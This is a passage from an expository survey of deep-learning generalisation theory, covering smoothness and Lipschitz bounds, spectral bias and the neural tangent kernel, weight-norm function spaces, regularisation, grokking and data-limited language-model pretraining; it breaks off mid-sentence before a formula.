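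Other results from Khromov and Singh make it hard to treat smoothness as a general measure of quality. Training increased the steepest slope 63-fold in a network with 256 neurons per layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536, so the untrained networks were smoother, though useless for prediction. Randomising more of the labels makes a network steeper only while it can still fit them. Beyond that point its outputs begin to flatten, and a completely flat function has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Very wide networks also fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did, although random labels contain nothing that helps with new images. Smoothness can therefore be informative only among networks that fit the same meaningful labels.

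### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image network give the wrong answer. If such a small change reverses a confident answer, the network must be steep in that direction, so its worst-case slope near real images is high. The nearest-point argument therefore cannot explain why the network does well on ordinary images.

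A function can be steep in the worst case but not on average. One example is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Suppose we change each input by 0.01. If we choose the direction of each change at random, the effects mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.06. If we match each direction to the sign of its weight, the effects all add up and the output moves by 3.07, 55 times as much. Ordinary new photographs are very unlikely to differ from training photographs in this way, so a network can have low average sensitivity and still have adversarial examples. Khromov and Singh found that slopes at adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images were only marginally higher than the steepest slopes at the originals, which suggests that such images need not lie in unusually steep regions.

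A low average slope does not guarantee good predictions either. A function can be zero everywhere except for a narrow spike at each training point, tall enough to give the right label. With 100 input variables, 50,000 spikes of height 1 and radius 0.1 occupy so little of the cube that the average squared slope is below 10⁻⁹³. This function is a lookup table that returns zero for almost every new input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, point out that a function can fit any data in this way with an exponentially small average slope, so they use the maximum slope instead.

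### The number of weights needed for a smooth fit

Fitting n labels takes roughly n adjustable weights. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more. If a function with p weights and d inputs has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε, where σ² is the noise variance, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(ε/σ)·√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. For a constant that doesn't grow with n or d, the function therefore needs about nd weights. Suppose that CIFAR-10 images were scaled to a length of about 1 and met the theorem's conditions. Leaving out constants and the factor ε/σ, the minimum would be 55 for 50,000 weights, about 10 for the 1.65 million in Zhang's Inception network, and 1 for 154 million.

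The theorem makes three main assumptions. The weights must be of limited size, and small changes to them must produce limited changes in the function. The labels must contain noise, because otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them perfectly. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that for any function f with Lipschitz constant L,

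Pr(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant. A smooth function of many such inputs is nearly constant. With c = L = 1 and d = 3,072, fewer than one input in a million gives an output more than 0.1 from the average. Inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

Random labels of +1 and −1 show why the result holds. A nearly constant function cannot be close to both values at many inputs, so the chance that one fixed function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For this purpose, a family with p weights contains about eᵖ different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

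This lower limit on steepness gives a reason why smooth networks may have to be overparametrised, but it doesn't show that large networks will be smooth or that smooth ones will predict well. Bubeck and Sellke's own example of a smooth fit learns nothing about new inputs. It places a bump of radius 1 at each training point and multiplies it by that point's label. On a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, random points are almost always more than 1 apart, so the bumps do not interfere, and the function fits every label with about nd parameters and a moderate Lipschitz constant. But a new point is also almost always more than 1 away from every training point, so the function outputs zero there.

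The assumption about inputs matters too. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that on general data, a number of weights proportional to n, the number of training examples, may be enough for a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real networks highly speculative. For MNIST, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predicted that a robust network needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ weights. In earlier experiments, networks became robust at between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ weights.

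They left open how fitting the data smoothly relates to good performance on new inputs that an adversary has altered. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this for noisy labels. If a function with Lipschitz constant L fits every noisy label exactly and an adversary can move each input by up to ρ, the gap between its training and true error under attack is at least σ² − L²ρ², where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Smoothness alone cannot close this gap, because a smoother function has lower training error under attack, but noise keeps its true error at σ² or above.

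### Does enforcing smoothness improve accuracy?

Training networks to be smoother while changing nothing else would test the explanation more directly than correlations do. Recent experiments only approximate this test. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) proves that its training method can lower a layer's Lipschitz constant and presents this as a reason for better generalisation. The method also changes the layer in other ways, so better accuracy would not show that the lower constant was responsible.

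Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, directly penalised the slopes of models built from products of simple curves. When they penalised the average squared slope over the whole input space, the models tended to vary mostly around the training points, much like the lookup table of spikes. They therefore penalised slopes only in small cubes around those points. These models consistently benefited from regularisation, and on most datasets they beat neural networks when both had overfitted. The neural networks benefited less from regularisation. The result therefore supports smoothness near the data as a useful inductive bias, but gives little reason to think it explains the success of ordinary networks.

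Making a network robust to adversarial examples can also lower its accuracy on ordinary images, and More and colleagues describe methods that explicitly trade one against the other. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos cite a 2021 study by Henry Gouk and colleagues in which limiting the Lipschitz constant of each layer improved generalisation, but Khromov and Singh observe that few practitioners have adopted such limits outside specialised areas. They suggest that large networks may already become smoother without these limits, in which case the smoothness would have to come from the architecture or from training.

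## Does training favour smooth functions?

Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Researchers call this spectral bias, or the frequency principle, and it could make networks smooth without any penalty on steepness. Like Barron's constant, it is defined by writing a function as a sum of waves. Frequency here means how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes, not how much fine detail an image contains. A classifier's output can vary slowly around a photograph of gravel, even though the photograph is full of detail.

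### The order in which networks learn waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The training data were 200 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one and missing it therefore added a hundred times as much to the squared error. In a similar network, small random changes to the trained weights damaged the high-frequency waves much more than the low-frequency ones, which suggests that high-frequency waves need finely tuned weights. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) independently reported the same order of learning.

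This order can protect a network from noise for a while. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart after adding a wave to the labels, and measured its error against the clean labels. When the wave was slow, the network fitted it early and predicted worse. When the wave was fast, the error fell early in training and rose again as the network began to fit the noise. Stopping when the error was lowest would therefore give a better classifier than training until the network fits the noisy labels exactly.

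### The neural tangent kernel

A linear approximation explains why some patterns take longer to learn. If the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the network's output is roughly

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. These slopes act as fixed features of the input x, and the output is a weighted sum of them. The neural tangent kernel compares the features of two inputs:

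K(x, z) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(z; θ₀)

It measures how much a training step that raises the output at z also raises it at x. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. One step of gradient descent then changes the errors to

e − ηKe

where K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Each step therefore multiplies the error along eigenvector i by (1 − ηλᵢ). With η = 0.5, ten steps leave about 0.1% of the error if λ = 1 but about 95% if λ = 0.01. Reducing the second error to 0.1% takes about 1,380 steps.

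Spectral bias also requires the slowly varying patterns to have the largest eigenvalues. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, study a network with one input and one layer of ReLU neurons with evenly spaced thresholds, where training changes only the output weights. Applying the network's kernel to a wave is roughly equivalent to integrating the wave four times. Each integration divides the wave's height by its frequency, so the eigenvalue falls as the fourth power of the frequency, and a wave of ten times the frequency takes about 10,000 times as many steps to learn.

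The eigenvalues also affect the final function. In this linear model, gradient descent ends at the weights that fit the training data and are closest to the starting weights. The weight change needed to produce a pattern of a given size is proportional to 1/√λ, so a pattern with λ = 0.01 needs ten times the change of one with λ = 1. The final function therefore favours slowly varying patterns, although it still fits any rapidly varying noise in the labels.

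Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) state in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* that the approximation becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide and the steps infinitely small. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) reports that the kernels of untrained networks only 1,024 neurons wide were already close to the infinite-width limit. The approximation fails when training changes the features, because K and its eigenvectors then change too, and the initial eigenvalues no longer determine what the network learns first. This limitation is serious because useful networks do change their features, and in experiments by Farné and colleagues the trained features worked better than random ones.

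### Spectral bias on real images

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, looked for spectral bias in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They could not measure every wave, because the number of waves grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In their first method, they used only the direction in which the images varied most, and compared the labels with the network's output, wave by wave, along that direction. The network matched the slow waves before the fast ones.

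Their second method covered all directions at once. They averaged each image's label with those of similar images, giving closer images more weight, and treated this average as the slow part of the labels and the remainder as the fast part. They then split the network's outputs in the same way. The error in the slow part fell much sooner than the error in the fast part. This held for a wide range of neighbourhood sizes and for three networks, including VGG16, a standard image network with 16 layers.

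This is good evidence that the bias occurs in practical networks, but it explains only part of their accuracy. Averaging the labels of nearby images is similar to copying the label of the nearest one, which does far worse than a trained network. A preference for low frequencies also leaves a great deal undecided when the inputs are images. Hong and colleagues point out that in d dimensions there are on the order of 2ᵈ clearly different low-frequency waves, so it takes exponentially many examples to tell even these apart.

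Gradual training does not have to favour low frequencies. Xu and colleagues compared a network with the Jacobi method, an older step-by-step procedure for solving equations, on a physics problem. The Jacobi method removed the high-frequency errors first. When they used a network to find the low-frequency part of the solution and then switched to the Jacobi method, they got an accurate answer sooner than with either alone.

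### Small weights and little bending

A preference for small weights also favours simple shapes, and for networks with one input the relationship can be calculated exactly. A neuron a·ReLU(wx + b) adds one kink to the graph, where the slope changes by |a·w|. Doubling w and b while halving a leaves the function unchanged, so many settings give the same kink. Among these, the setting with the smallest a² + w² has |a| = |w|, and half that sum then equals |a·w|, the change in slope.

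Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, used this to find the smallest weights that can produce a given function f. For one hidden layer of unlimited width, the minimum of half the sum of squared weights, leaving out the constants b, is

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral measures total bending by adding up every change in slope, upwards or downwards. The second term is there because even a straight line needs neurons to give it a slope.

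The plain and spiked networks described earlier both fit the points on y = x at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The plain network is a straight line, so its total bending is 0. The spiked network's slope goes from 1 to 41, then to −39 and back to 1, so its total bending is 40 + 80 + 40 = 160. The line still has a penalty of 2 because its slope is 1 at both ends, while the spiked function has a penalty of 160. The minimum weight norm is 2 for the line and about 17.9 for the spiked function.

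A single neuron that computes ReLU(x) also passes through all four points, and its weight penalty is 1, which is lower than the line's and the minimum for any fit. At x = −5, the line outputs −5 and ReLU(x) outputs 0. Every fit with the minimum penalty equals x between 0 and 3, but these fits can differ outside that range, so keeping the weights small determines the function between these training points but not beyond them.

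Savarese and colleagues prove that, for any set of points with one input, joining neighbouring points with straight segments gives a fit with the smallest possible overall weight size, provided that the slopes at the two ends are chosen well. Other fits can match this minimum, because a sudden crease needs no larger weights overall than a gradual curve with the same change in slope. When they trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons on ten points with a slight penalty on the weights, both reached the minimum overall weight size of 4.35 but learned different functions.

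Small weights and spectral bias both favour low-frequency waves. Between 0 and 2π, k full waves of height 1 have a total bending of 4k², so ten times the frequency means a hundred times the bending. But the formula gives the smallest weights that could produce a function, and training without a penalty may not find them.

### More than one input

Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the formula to d inputs. For each direction w and position b, let Rf(w, b) be the integral of f over the slice of points where w·x = b. If the network can add a straight-line term at no cost, d is odd and f is smooth enough, the smallest cost is a constant times

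∫∫ |∂ᵈ⁺¹Rf(w, b)/∂bᵈ⁺¹| db dw

With one input, a slice is a single point, and the formula again gives the total bending. With three inputs, the formula involves fourth derivatives, so the condition becomes more demanding as the number of inputs grows.

This formula penalises narrow bumps heavily. In three dimensions, the penalty for a bump of height 1 with profile (1 − r²)² is about 46 if its radius is 1 and about 460 if its radius is 0.1. Other measures of smoothness can fail to penalise such bumps. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos cite work by Benoit Dherin and colleagues, who argue that gradient-based training implicitly prefers functions with a low average squared slope. But the lookup table of narrow spikes also has a low average squared slope. Ongie and colleagues observe that if the penalty were based on fewer than d + 1 derivatives, spikes at the training points would be the fit with the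 lowest penalty.

Which functions a preference for small weights favours also depends on depth. A network with one hidden layer generally needs an infinite weight norm to represent a function of two or more inputs that is made of flat pieces and is zero outside a limited region. Ongie and colleagues give an example with two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent with small weights. They also prove that no kernel norm equals the minimum weight norm needed with one hidden layer. A network trained to keep its weights small therefore has a different bias from a very wide network that follows its tangent kernel, though both favour smooth functions.

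In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, Parhi and Nowak (2020) asked which function, among all those for which this cost is defined, best balances fitting n examples against keeping the cost low. One solution is always a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of at most n neurons, plus a straight-line term. Wider networks with the corresponding penalty on their weights therefore cannot achieve a better balance. Parhi and Nowak also showed that limiting the cost limits Rademacher complexity, which bounds the error on new data. The bound doesn't depend on the number of neurons, but it is useful only if some function with a low cost fits the data.

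### Activation functions and input encodings

Some recent work treats spectral bias as a general law. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) presents it as a property of deep ReLU networks. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) goes too far in calling it universal in such networks and inferring that, when the target varies rapidly, the output collapses to the target's slow part within any finite training budget. When Hong and colleagues repeated the ten-wave experiment, the ReLU network's error at frequency 50 stayed above 1%, but the network still learned most of that wave.

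Changing the activation function can remove the bias. Hong and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. In their network with evenly spaced thresholds, this makes all the eigenvalues similar in size, so the theory predicts that fast and slow waves take about equally long to learn. Experiments with shallow and deep networks matched this prediction. In the ten-wave experiment, the Hat network's training loss fell to about 10⁻²² within 800 passes through the data, while the ReLU network's was still about 10⁻³ after 80,000.

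Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Hat neurons improved accuracy on images. This counts against spectral bias as a complete explanation of why image classifiers predict well, because if it were the main reason, removing it should make them worse. The study is not a direct test, since it used different networks from theirs.

The input encoding also matters. Tancik and colleagues trained networks to predict a pixel's colour from its two coordinates, using a quarter of an image's pixels for training and the rest for testing. With plain coordinates, the usual bias towards slowly varying functions made predictions worse, and the networks produced blurry pictures. Replacing the coordinates with sines and cosines of many frequencies cut the squared error on unseen pixels to roughly a quarter for natural images and a sixteenth for images of text.

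Adding more high-frequency waves to the encoding can also increase test error. In a one-dimensional test with 32 training points, encodings with more high-frequency content always lowered the training error, but the test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, where the bias suited the target function. These tasks have few input variables and densely packed examples, unlike image classification, so the effect may differ in size there.

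Spectral bias also does not explain why deep networks do better than shallow ones, because shallow ReLU networks have it too. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* criticises researchers who nonetheless use spectral bias to explain the success of deep learning.

### Targets that are not smooth

A preference for smooth functions is harmful when similar inputs have different answers. The parity function multiplies together inputs that are each +1 or −1, so changing any single input reverses the answer. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible cases with ten inputs. On average, such a training set includes about two of a new case's ten nearest neighbours, all of which have the opposite answer. The network fitted the training cases but predicted the others badly. With so few examples, the sample contained slowly varying patterns that the full function lacks,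 and the network learned those instead.

Networks can learn some targets of this kind. In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can learn the product of a few inputs hidden among many irrelevant ones, even though flipping any relevant input reverses the answer. Small transformers can also learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They learn it from part of the addition table, often long after memorising that part. The usual set-up represents each number as a separate symbol, so no two numbers are more alike than any others. A sum's nearest neighbours are the sums that share one of its numbers, and their answers always differ from its own.

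Smoothness may still play a part after the network has changed its features. In a simple example, Rahaman and colleagues placed training points along a flower-shaped curve and found that the more petals the curve had, the more easily the network learned rapid waves along it. This is because a function that varies slowly across the plane can change quickly along a winding curve. In modular addition, the network must construct a suitable arrangement itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer learned to represent numbers as positions on circles and to add them by combining rotations. The answer varies smoothly with these positions, but a preference for smooth functions of the original inputs cannot explain how training produced the circles.

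## Do weight decay, dropout and data augmentation explain generalisation?

The small transformers that learn modular addition usually do so with the help of weight decay. Like dropout, data augmentation and early stopping, weight decay is a form of explicit regularisation, meaning that people add it to training deliberately. If explicit regularisation were the main reason networks generalise, much of the puzzle would disappear, because generalisation would come mainly from restraints that people had chosen to impose.

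### What each method does

Weight decay adds ½λ|w|² to the training loss, where |w| is the weight norm and λ sets the strength. The gradient of this penalty is λw, so a step of gradient descent becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

With weight decay, each training step shrinks every weight by the same small proportion, then applies the usual gradient update. With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a decay coefficient of λ = 1, a weight that no longer affects the loss halves in about 700 steps.

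In linear regression, we can work out exactly what the penalty suppresses. The table of training inputs has a singular value s for each of a set of perpendicular directions, and s is large if the inputs spread out widely along that direction. Let c be the part of the labels that matches the direction. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, the weight w along it minimises

½(sw − c)² + ½λw²

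The solution is w = cs/(s² + λ). Without the penalty it would be c/s, so weight decay multiplies the weight by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with s = 10 keeps 99% of its weight and one with s = 0.1 keeps 1%.

The penalty helps if the weak directions contain mostly noise. When s = 0.1, a label error of size 1 shifts the unpenalised weight by 1/s = 10, and the penalty reduces that shift to about 0.1. It also removes 99% of any real signal in the same direction. *On Generalization and Regularization in Deep Learning* (Lemberger, 2017) describes the choice of λ as a trade-off between variance (how much the predictions change from one training set to another) and bias (how far their average lies from the best prediction). In practice, people try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

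Early stopping ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum, usually when the error on held-out examples stops falling. In the same regression, t steps of gradient descent from zero multiply the unpenalised weight by 1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ. With η = 0.01 and t = 100, this factor is 100% for s = 10, 63% for s = 1 and 1% for s = 0.1. Weight decay with λ = 1 gives 99%, 50% and 1%, so stopping after t steps has roughly the same effect as weight decay with λ = 1/(ηt).

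Dropout sets each neuron's output to zero with probability p at every training step, and usually divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p to keep their average the same. If we apply it to the inputs of a linear model, the expected squared error on an example is

(y − w·x)² + [p/(1 − p)]·(w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

Dropout acts as a kind of weight decay that penalises the weights of large inputs more heavily. In a deep network, it also discourages neurons from depending on particular combinations of other neurons.

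Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and leaves their labels unchanged. Photographs, for example, may be randomly cropped or have their brightness and colour changed. Adding random noise to the inputs of a linear model amounts to weight decay, but cropping adds information that no penalty on the size of the weights contains. The people who choose the crops know that a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a shift of a few pixels, and cropping puts that knowledge into the training data.

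### Switching the regularisers off

Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with and without random crops and weight decay. These are their accuracies on the test set:

| Network | Number of weights | Crops and weight decay | Crops only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 89.05% | 89.31% | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 81.22% | 79.66% | 77.36% | 76.07% |
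| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | not tested | not tested | 53.35% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | not tested | not tested | 50.39% | 50.51% |

On this dataset, architecture affected accuracy far more than weight decay or crops. Weight decay changed accuracy by less than two points in every comparison, and in two of them accuracy was slightly higher without it. Crops added between three and four points. Removing both lowered Inception's accuracy by 3.3 points and AlexNet's by 5.2. With neither regulariser, Inception was 33 points more accurate than the three-layer fully connected network, although the fully connected network has more weights.

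The regularisers made a larger difference on ImageNet. The bigger Inception network labelled 77.84% of test images correctly with augmentation, dropout and weight decay, 72.95% with augmentation alone, and 59.80% with none of them. Removing all three reduced accuracy substantially, but guessing gets only 0.1% right, so the network kept most of its ability to label new images. Early stopping would also have helped. The network with only weight decay reached 72.57% during training and then fell back to 67.18%. These figures may slightly overstate the gain, because Zhang and colleagues found the peak on the same images they used for the final test. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit from stopping early.

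"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" concludes that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". It isn't necessary because the networks predict well without it, and it isn't sufficient because they can memorise random labels even with it. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly when trained with weight decay. On ImageNet, the larger Inception fitted 91% of the random labels with both dropout and weight decay.

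The claim about sufficiency depends on how strong the regularisation is. AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay on. Strong enough weight decay would stop any network from fitting them by keeping all its weights near zero, but it would also make the network useless.

The experiment shows that explicit regularisers are not necessary for generalisation, but it doesn't show which of the remaining influences prevents bad solutions. All these networks still learned by stochastic gradient descent, and the convolutional ones apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Inception also used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using averages over each batch of examples. Without it, the accuracy of the unregularised Inception fell from 85.75% to 82.00%. The experiment can also underestimate a regulariser's effect, because if two influences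 can each prevent the same mistake, removing only one changes little, even though both work.

Later experiments suggest that weight decay and gradient descent overlap in this way. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer image network with the same weight decay but different step sizes, then finished every run with the same small steps. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that started with large steps made fewer errors on new images. The size of the final weights therefore can't explain the difference.

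Their explanation starts from the loss that classifiers normally use, which keeps falling as long as the weights grow, even after every training label is right. As it approaches zero, so do the gradients for individual examples, and the randomness of stochastic gradient descent fades. Weight decay limits the growth, so the loss stays higher and the randomness continues. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average of the network's outputs along this noisy path then approaches those of a minimum of

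L(w) + ½λ|w|² + ησ²·|J(w)|²

where σ is the strength of the noise and J measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was lowest when this was about 0.005. That agrees with the conjecture but doesn't prove it. If it is right, weight decay improves image classifiers mainly by strengthening a preference that gradient descent already has.

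### Grokking

The best case for regularisation comes from networks that memorise first and generalise much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. In their best-known example, they trained it on half of the division table. The transformer fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it got hardly any of the other half right until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to master it. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

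On another table, weight decay helped more than any other method Power's group tried. With it, the transformer needed less than half as many examples as with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values worked almost as well as pulling them towards zero, so small weights can't fully explain the benefit. Regularisation didn't always succeed, though. The transformers never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

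Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with λ = 1. This is the network that adds numbers by combining rotations. Given a and b, it scores each possible answer c by a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

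for five values of k. Each term is largest when c is the right answer, and the five waves partly cancel for the wrong ones.

The researchers knew which waves carry the rule, so they could remove just those waves from the network's output at any point in training and measure how much worse it did on the training examples. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, removing them made little difference, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing them worsened performance more and more, so the network was building the rule while its test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy rose only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the memorised part disappeared.

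Weight decay may explain this sequence. Once the network fits the training data, the loss has little effect on the weights, and the penalty gradually moves the network towards solutions with smaller weights. For modular addition, implementing the rule requires a smaller weight norm than memorising the table. The weight norm fell throughout the later phases, and Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their set-up without weight decay or another regulariser. If the delay before generalisation depends on how fast the weights shrink, halving λ should double it. *Omnigrok* (2022) found that this roughly held for modular addition, except that networks with very weak decay generalised sooner than expected, perhaps because training itself has a regularising effect.

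More recent studies also find that weight decay is central. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that it was the dominant influence on grokking, but worked only within a narrow range of strengths. Five networks of the same width, with different architectures and activation functions, began to generalise at similar weight norms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the wave structure forms.

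Grokking can happen without weight decay. Power's group turned it off for their famous division curve, to show how late generalisation can begin. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) reports that networks trained on modular addition without weight decay also generalise perfectly in the end, though more gradually. In the minimal model of *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), the weight norms began to grow when test accuracy rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shrinking weights always cause grokking.

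Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that a simple model can grok without weight decay, and that too much weight decay can prevent it. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one useful input equal to εy, and d inputs z of pure noise. The model computes

uv·(εy) + w·z

and gradient descent adjusts u, v and w. In one of their experiments there are 400 examples and 360 noise inputs. The noise weights can fit most of the training labels by accident, and they do so early. The contribution of the useful input, θ = εuv, grows in proportion to its own size and to ε, so it starts very slowly when ε is small. As it grows, it takes over the fitting, the noise weights shrink, and test accuracy rises. No penalty is necessary for any of this, because the noise inputs cannot fit the last part of the labels and the useful one can.

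With weight decay, training ends at

θ = 1 − λ/(εq)

or at zero if this is negative. Here q is the share of the labels that the noise inputs cannot fit, about 0.1 in this case. If ε = 0.01, then θ reaches 1 without weight decay and 0.9 with λ = 0.0001, and both models get at least 95% of new examples right. With λ = 0.001 it falls to zero, and the model never does better than guessing. The reason is that a weak input needs large weights. Using it fully takes u = v = 10, with squares that add up to 200, whereas those of the noise weights add up to only about 9. So here weight decay favours memorising, the opposite of its effect in modular addition.

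This model is a poor stand-in for an overparametrised network, because it has fewer weights than examples and stops generalising if the noise inputs outnumber the examples. It does show that the benefit of weight decay depends on whether fitting the rule takes less weight than fitting the accidental patterns. In a more general account, which *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) calls the most promising, the network first fits the data much as a fixed kernel would, and weak regularisation, either explicit or from the training process itself, later makes it learn new features.

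Grokking is also an unusual case. Power's group saw it mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. When Nanda and colleagues trained on more of the addition table, training and test loss fell together. Researchers have produced grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews, but according to *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases*, they did so by starting with unusually large weights and using a small amount of weight decay.

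### Training on each example once

Large language models have generally been trained on so much text that training went through it only about once. In a single pass, every update uses text the model has not trained on before, so the training loss already estimates the loss on new text, and a regulariser has almost no generalisation gap to close.

D'Angelo and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million weights. The generalisation gap was close to zero even without weight decay, but models with weight decay finished with a slightly lower training loss because their effective step size was different. Weight decay makes the weights smaller, so a step of the same length changes their direction more. The effective step size is about η/|w|, where η is the learning rate and |w| is the norm of the weights. When the researchers trained without weight decay but adjusted η to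 give the same effective step size, they reproduced the whole loss curve.

A bound for simple linear problems suggests why this lowers the final loss. After t steps, the excess risk is at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗ·|w₀ − w*|² + ησ²

where w₀ is the starting point, w* the best solution, μ the lowest curvature of the loss and σ² the noise in the gradients. Larger steps make the first term shrink faster but increase the second. Training schedules reduce η towards the end, which removes most of the second term and leaves the benefit of the faster start. Weight decay also had a practical use that the adjusted schedule could not replace. With the low-precision arithmetic common in large training runs, some models without it broke down late in training and never recovered.

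*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), however, found no improvement from weight decay when it compared models with a billion weights, trained once through 96 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The two studies differ on whether weight decay helps optimisation, but it did not reduce overfitting in either.

Dropout appears to harm language models that train on their data only once. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested setting it to zero for the first pass through the data. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token. The models without dropout had the lowest loss and did best on tests of grammar, question answering and inference. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than leaving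 it out. Dropout rates had already been falling in practice, from around 50% in early use to 10% in BERT and GPT-2, and the developers of LLaMA reported none.

### When the text runs out

Computing power has grown much faster than the supply of text, so developers increasingly have a reason to train on the same text many times, but this brings back overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, making too many passes through the data worsened predictions on new text, and so did using too large a model. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes and the step size for each.

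Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. The best values rose from 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. With these values, larger models always did better, and the loss on new text followed

3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of weights in billions. Four model sizes are not many from which to predict the limit of 3.43, but the reversal is clear. Kim and colleagues tuned the step size in both sets of experiments, so a poorly chosen step size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

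*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 100 million tokens. For a model with 257 million weights, strong weight decay lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. This is equivalent to reducing the model's uncertainty from a choice between 48 equally likely tokens to a choice between 31. With strong decay, ordinary language models and diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, were about equal. Diffusion models had seemed better suited to repeated data in an earlier comparison, and they did have a lower loss when decay was weak, at 3.60 against 3.88.

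Hiding tokens at random, a form of data augmentation, still helped a little. When Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary models on copies of the text with some tokens hidden, the loss of their largest model fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that with 200 to 400 million tokens, the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, measured how the best weight decay changes with scale, using 110 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of passes. Their formula is

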